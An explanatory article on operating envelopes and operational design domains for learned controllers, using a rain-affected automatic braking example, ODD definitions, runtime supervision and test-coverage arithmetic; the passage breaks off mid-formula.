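# Operating envelopes for learned controllers: defining tested conditions, detecting their edge and acting there

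## Learned controllers and the limits of testing

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as how hard to brake, how far to move a rudder or how tightly to close a gripper. Engineers still often write the rule for this by hand, but in a growing number of cars, aircraft and robots the rule is a trained model, usually a neural network, and the case for its safety rests largely on tests. No test programme covers every condition the machine will meet. A controller's operating envelope is the set of conditions and system states for which there is evidence that the controller is safe enough to use. Outside the envelope, the controller still produces commands, but there is no evidence of how good they are.

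### The control loop

Engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*. For an automatic brake, the plant is the car on its road. The *state* is the set of quantities that determine what the plant does next, such as the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Sensors supply an *observation*, a partial and noisy view of the state, such as a camera image. The controller uses the observation to compute an *action*, such as a braking force. The action changes the state, the sensors take a new observation, and the cycle repeats, typically many times a second. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write one cycle as x⁺ = F(x, u), where x is the present state, u is the action, x⁺ is the next state and F is the physics of the plant.

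Many systems divide the work of control between two components. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a typical layout in which a perception component interprets the sensor data and a separate controller chooses the action. Either component may be a neural network. An end-to-end design uses one network for both tasks.

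A learned controller acquires its mapping from observations to actions through data or trial and error. For a hand-designed controller, the designer writes down a model of the plant, derives a rule from it and can check the rule against the model. In *imitation learning*, developers record an expert, usually a person, and adjust the controller until its actions match the expert's. In *reinforcement learning*, the controller tries out actions, mostly in a simulator, and a numerical reward guides its adjustment.

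An early self-driving van shows what developers gain and lose by training a controller instead of programming it. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, Carnegie Mellon University, around 1990) describes ALVINN, a small network that learned to steer in about five minutes from a human driver's example. A programmer would have had to choose the relevant road features, write detectors for them and devise a steering rule, then repeat the work for each kind of road. ALVINN learned its own features. On one poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, it drove well in the direction used for training but swerved from side to side in the other. Pomerleau inspected the network and found that it had only weak detectors for the road itself. It had relied on the ditch, which was now on the left, so test runs in the training direction would not have revealed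 the problem, however many there were.

Suppose the car's automatic brake is a learned controller that its developers trained and tested on dry roads at speeds of up to 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour). It passed every test. Then it starts to rain. What should the controller do?

### Between the examples and beyond them

Test results carry over to operation only if the test conditions resemble the operating conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the closed-world assumption that training, test and operating data all come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of situations in the same proportions. A change in the mix is a *distribution shift*, and one of the paper's examples is more rain than the designers anticipated. After a shift, the test score no longer estimates the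 controller's error in operation.

The way networks fit data determines how large that error can grow. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometry for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type. Such a network approximates a curve with straight pieces. Where training examples are dense, the pieces are short and lie close to the curve. If the pieces have width h and join at points on the curve, the error is of the order of h² × max|f″| / 8, where f″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Halving the width therefore cuts the error to a quarter. Beyond the last example, no data constrain the outermost piece, which continues in a straight line indefinitely.

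Stopping distance, for example, grows roughly with the square of speed. If a ReLU network were fitted to stopping distances at speeds up to 25 metres per second, its predictions above that speed would eventually follow a straight line while the true curve kept steepening. The network would come to underestimate the distance, and the error would grow with speed. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that ReLU networks generally extrapolate badly unless the target is itself linear along each direction. The output does not reliably indicate the problem either. Rocha and colleagues cite an earlier proof that these networks can produce arbitrarily high confidence far from their data.

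Other types of unit continue the curve differently, though no more reliably. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network of smooth units on the sine curve between −π and π. Its relative error was 0.3 per cent there and about 156 per cent between π and 3π. When they gave an identical network sin x and cos x as inputs in place of x, the error outside the training window fell to 0.3 per cent. The first network evidently had enough capacity but lacked the information that the curve repeats. Data from a single period do not establish that it does, since a ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1 per cent of the sine over the training window and diverges sharply from it beyond.

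The same paper proves a limit on how reliably data from inside the window can distinguish two candidate processes. Suppose the processes differ by an average of ε (a root mean square) inside the window, and each of n measurements carries random noise of size σ. For any test applied to the data, the probability of a correct identification is at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ) for at least one of the two processes, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 measurements and a difference of one thousandth of the noise, this limit is 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The limit also applies to cross-validation and held-out test sets if their data come from the same window. Measurements from just beyond the window can distinguish the processes because they begin to diverge there.

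The problem is worse for the braking controller, because a rule that brakes earlier on wet roads and a rule that ignores wetness give identical commands on every dry road. ε is therefore zero, and the ceiling is exactly one half, however many dry kilometres the developers add.

Large pretrained models bring in knowledge from elsewhere, and sometimes it is the right knowledge. Aguilar and colleagues gave the sine data to TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, and it continued the curve with an error of 8.9 per cent. When they gave it data from the polynomial, it continued those as a sine wave too, with an error of 99.8 per cent. The data had not changed enough inside the window to override the model's prior. A braking controller built on a pretrained model might likewise handle rain sensibly, but dry-road tests would not show whether it does.

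### How errors compound in a closed loop

Unlike a forecasting error, a control error changes the next input, because each action helps determine the next observation. If the braking controller learned by imitating careful drivers who always began to brake in good time, the recordings contain no case of a car that is already too close and still travelling fast. When the controller brakes slightly late, the car reaches a combination of speed and gap that is absent from the recordings. The next action is therefore less reliable and may take the car even further from the recorded conditions. This process, called *compounding error*, can begin inside the conditions of training, even without rain. Because of it, a low error in matching the expert's actions does not guarantee success once the controller runs the machine, as *Physical AI* (2026) warns.

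Pomerleau had already seen that a person who drives down the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back to it. He shifted and rotated each camera image in software to produce 14 further views, as if the van were out of position, and paired each view with a corrected steering direction. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presents a more general remedy, DAgger (short for data aggregation), and tests it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. In DAgger, developers let the learned controller run, ask the expert for the correct action in the states the controller reached, add those answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

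Without such corrections, the error can grow severely even in stable systems, where the effect of any small disturbance dies away exponentially fast. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, in some of these systems, the error of every smooth, deterministic imitator in operation exceeds its error on the expert's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that cannot be told apart from the recordings. Each expert stabilises its own system but destabilises the other, so an imitator that closely copies the recorded behaviour must go wrong on one of them.

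This theorem describes the worst case. The same paper explains that compounding stays limited if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out over the possible states, and in its experiments more complex controllers, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, did much better. It is less clear how much compounding matters in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines why robots often perform better when they carry out a series of predicted actions before taking a new observation. The prevailing explanation was that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. The paper found that this mattered, but much less than the fact that human demonstrators act on memory of earlier moments, which the robots' controllers lacked.

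Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch between the states an expert visits and those the model reaches, because the model trains on states that its own actions produce. But those states usually come from a simulator, so the controller depends on the simulator's physics.

### The braking controller in rain

Rain blurs the camera image, which changes the controller's observation, and reduces tyre grip, which changes the plant. Hodge and colleagues likewise distinguish shifts in what a system senses from shifts in the dynamics of its environment. Each kind of shift needs separate evidence, because a controller could cope with one and fail at the other.

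Cai and Koutsoukos built a simulated emergency brake that closely matches the example on the sensing side. A car approaches a stationary vehicle at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour from about 100 metres away. A neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning sets the braking force so that the car should stop 1 to 3 metres short. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the perception network with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100. In tests under those conditions its average error was 0.56 metres, and in one typical run the car stopped 1.98 metres from the obstacle. In another run the rain setting rose above 20, the distance error reached almost 11 metres, and the car hit the vehicle. The simulated rain changed the camera images but not the tyres' grip, so the perception error alone caused the collision.

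*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two driving controllers on the same scenes with the same rewards but different vehicle physics. The first learned with a simplified vehicle that has no suspension and never slips sideways. It reached its destination 100 per cent of the time with that vehicle but 47.3 per cent of the time with a more realistic one, and the share of cars in collisions rose from 3.4 to 14.7 per cent. The second controller learned with the realistic vehicle. When it was switched to the simplified one, it reached its destination 99.5 per cent of the time, but its collision rate rose from 4.6 to 48.2 per cent. Physics that seems easier can therefore also be outside what a controller has learned to handle.

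Their comparison of wet and dry roads gave a milder result. On a moderately wet surface, a controller trained only on dry roads did about as well as one also trained on wet roads, with 78.0 against 77.9 per cent reaching their destination and 6.3 against 5.9 per cent colliding. But the dry-only controller's close calls were more severe, requiring an average peak deceleration of 58.7 metres per second squared to avoid a crash, against 27.8 for the other. No ordinary car can brake at even the lower rate, so the figures are best read as an index of severity. Part of the gap also appeared on dry asphalt (50.2 against 37.1), and nobody has checked the friction model against measured braking. Stronger changes in grip seem to matter more. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) reports that controllers with some training on ice consistently handled abrupt changes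 of friction better than those trained on asphalt alone.

The braking controller may or may not work in light rain. A condition outside the envelope lacks evidence of safety, but it isn't necessarily dangerous. The developers can, and probably should, add wet roads to the training and test data. That would extend the envelope, but ice, worn tyres and a dirty lens may still lie outside it.

### Supervising the controller

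Since testing leaves such gaps, engineers also check the controller while it operates. *Runtime assurance* is an architecture in which a trusted component, here called the supervisor, oversees an unverified controller and overrides it when necessary. In the design Hobbs and colleagues describe, the supervisor receives the state and the controller's proposed action, and changes the action only when safety requires it. The supervisor does not depend on how the controller chose the action, so engineers can verify it separately and need not repeat that work whenever the network changes. If the braking controller reaches the edge of its envelope, the supervisor can *constrain* it, for instance by enforcing a lower speed or a stronger braking command. It can also *fall back* to a simpler, separately verified controller that stops the car, or *escalate* by asking a human to decide, advise or take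 control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes including such a supervisory layer in systems built on large models, arguing that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole system will fail safely after a distribution shift.

Aircraft had such protection before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds and loads it can safely bear, and flight-envelope protection stops the pilot's commands from taking it outside that range. In the late 1980s the Airbus A320 became the first airliner with full protection. If its pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the flight computers hold the nose below the angle at which the wings would stall. The pilot here corresponds to the unverified controller. Automatic intervention also carries risks.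 In 2018 and 2019 a flight-control function called MCAS, acting on faulty sensor readings, pushed two Boeing 737 MAX airliners into dives that killed 346 people.

Engineers can calculate an airliner's envelope from its structure and aerodynamics, then confirm it in flight. Developers can rarely calculate the envelope of a learned controller, so they have to draw its boundary from the evidence they have collected.

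## What an operating envelope is

An operating envelope is easy to confuse with four other regions: the conditions developers designed the controller for, the conditions they tested it in, the distribution of its training data, and the safe states of the physical system. These regions usually overlap, but a situation can lie inside one and outside another.

### Four overlapping regions

Suppose the developers of the braking controller have now added wet roads to the training and test data. They write down the conditions in which drivers may use it: paved roads, daylight, speeds up to 25 metres per second, no more than moderate rain, no snow or ice, and tyres with at least 3 millimetres of tread. This is the controller's *operational design domain* (ODD), the written list of external and system conditions that an automated system is designed to work in.

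The tested conditions are those of the developers' recorded test runs, a finite number of points spread through the ODD and sometimes beyond it. A situation can be in the training distribution but rare there. The *safe set* is the set of plant states that break no safety requirement. If the requirement is to stay at least 1 metre from the vehicle ahead, the safe set contains every state with a gap of 1 metre or more. Retraining the controller does not change the safe set.

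The table places five situations in these regions. In all but the last, the car is 80 metres from a stationary vehicle.

| Situation | In the ODD? | Tested? | In the training data? | Safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 20 metres per second | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Light snow | No | No | Yes, but rare | Yes |
| Dry test track, 28 metres per second | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moderate rain, worn tyres and low sun | Yes | No | No | Yes |
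| Dry road, half a metre from the vehicle ahead | Yes | No | No | No |

Snow is in the training data because the recording cars drove through it on a few winter days. The model may have learned something useful about it, but nobody has checked. The developers did test at 28 metres per second, to find out how much margin they had above the permitted speed. Rain, worn tyres and low sun together are the most troublesome of the five cases, because the car is allowed to operate in them although no test result supports that.

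In the last row, the road is ordinary but the car is too close. A state can also be safe for the moment and still lead to a crash. At 25 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, the car breaks no requirement, but if its maximum deceleration is 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 45 metres to stop.

The operating envelope differs from each of these regions. It is based mainly on test results, but it can extend slightly beyond the tested points where there is good reason to expect the same result. For example, it can include 21 metres per second if the controller has passed at 20 and 22. It excludes tested conditions in which the controller failed. Developers should draw the ODD inside the envelope, but listing a condition in the ODD does not guarantee that it lies there.

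### Definitions for roads and aircraft

The term ODD comes from the car industry. The engineering standards body SAE International defines it in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation, and California adopted nearly the same wording in April 2026. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a given automated driving system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics. The SAE definition, which the industry standards body ASAM quotes in full, also mentions geographical restrictions. California's list omits these but is open-ended, so it does not exclude them.

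An *ODD exit* is the moment at which actual conditions stop meeting the ODD. California's regulations don't define the term, but they require that on an ODD exit either the user takes over the driving or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. An exit can happen because the car drives into new conditions, the weather changes, or part of the car fails. It can also go unnoticed, so *Operational Design Domain*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, calls for a continuous check of actual conditions against the written specification, in which a mismatch triggers an exit event in the software.

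Such a check needs a specification that a computer can evaluate. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, builds one from attributes and statements. An attribute, such as road type, takes a value at each time t and place (x, y). A statement compares an attribute with a fixed value. His example has three:

- road type = motorway
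- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 kilometres per hour

Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, and the vehicle is inside the ODD while all three are true. An ODD exit is the first moment any of them becomes false. Shakeri also distinguishes the domain, which may contain infinitely many situations, from the finite list that specifies it. Engineers often use "ODD" for both.

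The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, uses the term ODD differently from the car industry. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the *operational domain* covers the conditions in which a whole AI-based system should work as intended. The ODD applies to the machine-learning component inside that system, which includes the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, warn that the car industry's ODD therefore corresponds to EASA's operational domain, not its ODD. The phrase "component ODD" distinguishes EASA's ODD from the car industry's.

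In EASA's terms, the braking developers' list of roads, weather and tyres is an operational domain. The perception network that estimates distance from camera images needs a component ODD, with parameters such as brightness, contrast, blur and the distance to the obstacle. Tread depth belongs in the component ODD of the network that chooses the braking force, not the perception network's, because worn tyres do not change the image. EASA expects developers to trace each component parameter to the matching system-level parameter where one exists. Werner and colleagues explain that developers then use the component ODD to decide what data they need and how the component should behave when its inputs are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning unlike those it was trained or tested on.

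EASA's component ODD includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. Suppose the braking controller brakes late in 1 of every 1,000 stops on dry roads and in 10 of every 1,000 in rain. If 5 per cent of stops happen in rain, the overall rate is about 1.5 per 1,000. In a city where 40 per cent of stops happen in rain, the rate is 4.6 per 1,000. All those stops are within the listed ranges, so the controller has not left its ODD in the car industry's sense. In EASA's sense, the component may well be outside its ODD, although nobody could tell from a single observation.

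The 2024 paper did not cover controllers trained by trial and error. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation in which the human may be absent. The consultation ran until August.

### Scenarios and parameters

A list of conditions does not describe what happens within them, and the two industries supply that information in different ways. Road engineers rely mostly on *scenarios*, descriptions of how a situation unfolds, such as a car that cuts in 20 metres ahead and then brakes. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the assessment of fully automated vehicles "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use. ASAM treats the possible scenarios as depending on the ODD. For example, a shuttle on a fixed urban route will meet pedestrians and cyclists, whereas a system for dry, divided motorways should rarely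 meet them.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data that a model will receive. It describes an ODD by three kinds of parameters: environmental ones such as air temperature, operational ones such as altitude, and system health, such as whether the component must still work after a sensor fails. Each parameter has a range of permitted values and, where relevant, a distribution. Together the ranges form a box with one dimension per parameter. The ODD is usually only part of this box, because some combinations of values cannot occur or lie outside the intended use.

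One example is a component for use during take-off. Its specification allows airspeeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The combination of Mach 0 and 15,000 feet falls within these ranges but never occurs, because no airport is that high. The developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, and the rest of the component has to stop inputs from lower altitudes from reaching it. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If operators fly them with this component, the airspeeds in actual use extend to about Mach 0.5, beyond both the component's specification and the model's operational design domain (ODD).

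The parameter approach makes it easier to compare an ODD with a data set, since developers can plot both along the same axes and look for gaps. It is worse at describing events that depend on timing. At one instant, a car that cuts in and brakes could have the same speed and gap as a car that has been in front for a minute. Scenarios capture that difference, but a collection of scenarios has no natural boundary, so it is harder to tell what is missing. A learned driving controller probably needs both approaches.

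### Rain, worn tyres and low sun

Even a complete list of parameters and ranges does not show whether the controller can cope with every combination of permitted values. The braking controller at 25 metres per second provides an example, with invented but plausible figures. The braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. On a dry road the car slows by 7 metres per second squared with new or worn tyres, because tread matters mainly for clearing water. On a wet road it manages 5 with new tyres and 3.5 with worn ones. The camera detects a stationary vehicle at 100 metres, or at 70 metres when the sun is low. The table leaves out reaction time.

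| Road and tyres | Braking distance | High sun (detection at 100 m) | Low sun (detection at 70 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, new tyres | 45 m | Stops | Stops |
| Dry, worn tyres | 45 m | Stops | Stops |
| Wet, new tyres | 63 m | Stops | Stops |
| Wet, worn tyres | 89 m | Stops | Hits the vehicle at about 42 km/h |

The controller passes every test in which one or two conditions are difficult and fails only when all three are. A developer who varied only one or two conditions at a time would see no failures, and the resulting ODD would allow the combination of three that leads to a collision.

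Kaakai and colleagues define an *edge case* as one with a single parameter at the end of its range, and a *corner case* as one with several parameters at their limits at once. They require correct behaviour in both, except at corners that cannot occur. The failure in the table is a corner case, so this rule would expose it. But a box with k parameters has 2ᵏ corners, which is 8 for three parameters and more than a million for twenty. A learned controller may also fail in the middle of the box, where no extreme value signals a problem.

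Developers who know about an interaction can write it into the ODD. EASA's definition allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, so the braking developers could lower the speed limit to 20 metres per second when the road is wet and the sun is low. Even with worn tyres, the car would then stop in 57 metres, 13 metres short of the vehicle. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for UN guidance on automated vehicles from a research group at the University of Warwick, would have safety cases cover dependencies between the values of ODD attributes as well as between the attributes. The values matter because tyre wear, for example, greatly affects stopping distance on a wet road but hardly affects it on a dry one.

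However, engineers can only write down a dependency between conditions if they know about it. Tyre physics gives them reason to test rain and wear together, but they have much less theory for predicting which combinations of glare, spray and road colour will cause a particular neural network to make errors.

### Conditions the list does not capture

The braking car has no sensor for tread depth. A garage can measure it at each service, so the 3-millimetre limit can be partly enforced, but between services the tyres can wear below the limit without any signal to the controller. The software then continues as before even though the car is outside its ODD.

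The problem is worse when the ODD omits the relevant condition altogether. Two dry roads can look alike to the camera but differ in grip because one has a film of diesel on it. If the ODD specifies dry roads but has no parameter for grip, both roads are inside it. Kaakai and colleagues use the term *novelty* for data that fall within the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the developers had included the missing parameter. In their flight example, the ODD lists altitude and Mach number but omits air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the model receives an ordinary-looking input that requires a different response.

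Monitoring the inputs may not reveal novelty, and Kaakai and colleagues argue that if developers could detect the missing feature, they would already have made it a parameter. This seems slightly too pessimistic, because developers can also overlook a feature that their sensors record. Sometimes a monitor can detect the consequences even if it can't detect the cause. For example, it could detect that the car is slowing less than it should for the braking command.

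Another difficulty is that the SAE definition can be read in two ways that give opposite answers for a rare event. Suppose a storm has flooded an underpass on a permitted road, but the rain has stopped, it is daylight, and the car is below the speed limit. Every item on the list is satisfied, so the flooded underpass is inside the ODD. But nobody designed the controller to handle half a metre of water, so the underpass is outside the ODD if we apply the phrase "specifically designed to function". Shakeri criticises the definition for leaving terms such as "operating condition" undefined.

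The question has practical importance because the robotaxi company Waymo has had to recall its software over flooded roads. Developers can add standing water to the list once they think of it, but tests may not reveal it. If cars encounter such a flood on average once per million kilometres, a test programme of 200,000 kilometres has about an 82 per cent chance (e^(−0.2)) of including none. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 20,000 kilometres a year would encounter about twenty a year. California's regulations partly address this problem by providing that a manufacturer's safety case may describe how its testing covers "unknown unsafe" scenarios as well as known ones.

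### A promise or a fact?

Nothing in the braking network's weights marks 25 metres per second as a limit. The network computes a braking force in the same way at 26 as at 24. One can therefore argue that an ODD is a promise by the developer rather than a fact about the model. The standard definitions support this view, because they refer to what a system was designed for, which the developer decides.

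Recent international rules also leave much of the decision to developers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, manufacturers describe the ODD themselves, including its geography, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. They then argue in a safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk, without having to meet numerical performance thresholds. In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the drafting group's Japanese co-chair likewise told delegates that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail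 tests. A manufacturer could thus declare an ODD wider than its evidence supports, and an authority would have to examine the evidence to find out.

Shakeri takes nearly the opposite view of the ODD. He treats it as a property of a specific vehicle, so it changes whenever the vehicle's sensors or design change. On that view, a developer's list can be wrong. The disagreement is partly about words, since Shakeri's ODD is closer to an operating envelope than to a promise. If developers replace the braking car's camera with a worse one, the written ODD stays the same until someone edits it, but the old test results no longer support it.

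Regulators can enforce a written boundary, which is the reply to the promise argument. California requires the ODD of a driverless heavy truck to confine it to specified routes that are legal for its size and weight. It also bars these trucks from local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as freight hubs and fuelling stations. An official can establish a breach from a map and the truck's position, without knowing anything about its neural networks. The truck's software can make the same comparison before the truck turns into a street. Neither check would be possible if the only limit were the model's tendency to perform worse on some roads.

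This kind of enforcement keeps a truck on its permitted routes, but it cannot establish that the truck drives safely there. To address safety, California separately requires manufacturers to test their vehicles in controlled conditions that simulate each intended ODD "as closely as practicable" before testing on public roads. Manufacturers must also have reasonably determined that the vehicles are safe to operate in each ODD, a judgement the regulations initially leave to them.

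## What it takes to validate an envelope

To judge whether its vehicles are safe throughout an ODD, a manufacturer can test the controller in every part of the ODD, operate it long enough to establish an upper bound on its failure rate, or prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen. These methods support different claims, and each claim depends on its own assumptions.

### Covering the whole domain

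*Coverage* is the share of cells in a divided-up envelope in which developers have run at least one test. EASA asks for it in two objectives of its 2024 concept paper, which are guidance rather than binding rules. Under objective DM-08, developers should confirm that their test data cover the whole component ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Under objective LM-16, they should evaluate the trained model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". They should also check across the whole ODD that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not upset the model's output.

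A data set is complete if it covers every part of the ODD, and representative if it contains each situation in the same proportion as in operation. A single data set is rarely both, because a representative sample will probably miss the rarest conditions. Developers can fill the gap by deliberately adding drives in those conditions, but they then have to reweight the results before estimating an overall failure rate.

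EASA suggests one way to assess completeness, which is to divide the range of each parameter into bins and count the data points in each cell, meaning each combination of bins. Developers have to choose the bin widths themselves because, as Werner and colleagues point out, EASA does not prescribe a method. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adds that in an earlier trial, EASA and the aerospace company Collins combined only two categories, mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by eye.

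The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten bins each give 10 billion cells. At one simulated test per second, a single simulator would need about 317 years to cover them all. Ten thousand simulators in parallel would need 12 days, but two more parameters would raise that to more than three years.

Covering pairs is far cheaper. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, which have 4,500 combinations of bins between them. Each test covers 45 of these combinations at once, so a few hundred well-chosen tests are enough. But tests of every pair can miss a failure that needs three conditions. The braking controller has such a failure on a wet road with worn tyres and low sun. These four tests contain every pair of values:

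| Road | Tyres | Sun | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | New | High | Stops |
| Dry | Worn | Low | Stops |
| Wet | New | Low | Stops |
| Wet | Worn | High | Stops |

The controller passes all four, but they don't include the combination that leads to a collision. DM-08 is stricter because it refers to the whole ODD, although the phrase "necessary level" doesn't specify how finely developers must divide the ODD.

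### VerticalCAS, cell by cell

Stefani and colleagues carried out the full count for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
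| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells in total** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

The simplification removes 99.7 per cent of the cells. The intruder flew level in all the scenarios, so its vertical rate needs only one bin. The previous advisory also gets one bin, because it keeps the advice consistent from one moment to the next and does not describe the geometry of the encounter.

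The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but they fell in only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36 per cent). Each covered cell contained about 300 rows on average. The data came from a narrow set of encounters that nobody had designed for coverage.

Stefani and colleagues then used two constraints to remove cells that do not need a test. The first follows from the physics of the encounter. Two aircraft are in conflict if they are within 100 feet of each other vertically at the closest approach. With a level intruder, the aircraft can close the vertical gap by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the relative altitude is at most

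h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

This limit is 633 feet at ten seconds before the closest approach and the full 1,500 feet at about 26 seconds or more. The other constraint removes encounters where the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the aircraft with VerticalCAS is below the intruder and descending.

The altitude limit alone removes about a fifth of the cells and the rule on diverging aircraft about half. Together they cut the space by 60.2 per cent, to 76,416 cells. The recorded data covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62 per cent. Coverage fell because the constraints removed more than two thirds of the covered cells. A script lists the 74,415 uncovered cells, and developers can turn each into a new scenario, run it and repeat the count.

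Stefani and colleagues argue that the constraints discard no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which holds whatever the controller does. The rule on diverging aircraft seems weaker. An aircraft that is below the intruder and descending moves away only while it keeps descending, and a faulty advisory to climb could bring it back. The rule removes the cells in which a test would reveal such an advisory.

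The earlier simplification matters even more. If the intruder can also climb or descend, the gap can close twice as fast, and the altitude limit reaches its full range at 13 seconds instead of 26. Testing all 76,416 cells would therefore still leave most of the original five-variable space untested. The study is a proof of concept, kept small to make the method easy to follow.

### Faults inside covered cells

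Each cell in this grid spans 30 feet in height, 200 feet per minute in speed and one second in time. A cell counts as covered once one scenario falls within it, even though the network may give different advice elsewhere in the cell. If the advice is wrong in 1 per cent of the cell, a single random test will miss the fault 99 per cent of the time.

A test can also hit a fault without revealing it. Stefani and colleagues cite a model from software engineering in which a test reveals a fault only if three things happen: the test runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a cell ensures only the first of these. Suppose the braking car's perception network overestimates distances by 5 metres in a certain light. If the test begins with 30 metres to spare, the car still stops in time and passes the test.

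The grid may also leave out a relevant parameter. Werner and colleagues note that a domain is complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute. Even 100 per cent coverage of the grid would not reveal that a parameter was missing, such as grip on the road with the diesel film.

Running more tests in each cell makes small faults easier to find. If a fault fills 1 per cent of a cell, one random test has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 300 random tests, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Doing this for all 76,416 cells would take about 23 million tests.

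### Failure-free operation

The same arithmetic applies to kilometres and flight hours. Suppose serious failures of the braking controller happen independently of one another, at a constant but unknown rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving T kilometres without a failure is then e^(−λT). If λT = 3, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. A controller with a rate of 3/T or higher would therefore complete a failure-free run of T kilometres at most 5 per cent of the time. After such a run, engineers can state with 95 per cent confidence that

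λ < 3/T.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It also works for separate trials, such as emergency stops. If a controller makes n stops without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability of failure per stop is about 3/n. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, not how likely this controller is to be safe. That likelihood also depends on what engineers knew about the controller beforehand.

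To show that serious failures happen less than once in 10 million kilometres, the braking developers need 30 million kilometres without one. A hundred test cars, each driving 20,000 kilometres a year, would take 15 years. A single failure raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the developers would need 47 million kilometres in total. Aircraft designers usually have to show that a catastrophic failure is rarer than once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need 750 years to demonstrate this by operation alone. Simulated hours cost much less, but they bound the failure rate only in the simulator.

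The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 5 per cent of the 30 million failure-free kilometres were in rain. Those 1.5 million kilometres bound the failure rate in rain at one per 500,000 kilometres, 20 times weaker than the overall bound. If the cars then move to a city where 40 per cent of driving is in rain, the bound on the overall rate weakens eightfold, to one failure per 1.25 million kilometres, because rain is eight times as common. The test gives no bound for snow, which it did not include.

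Some statistical bounds start from the training data instead. EASA asks developers for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on the difference between a model's average error in development and in operation. A classical formula for it is

√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

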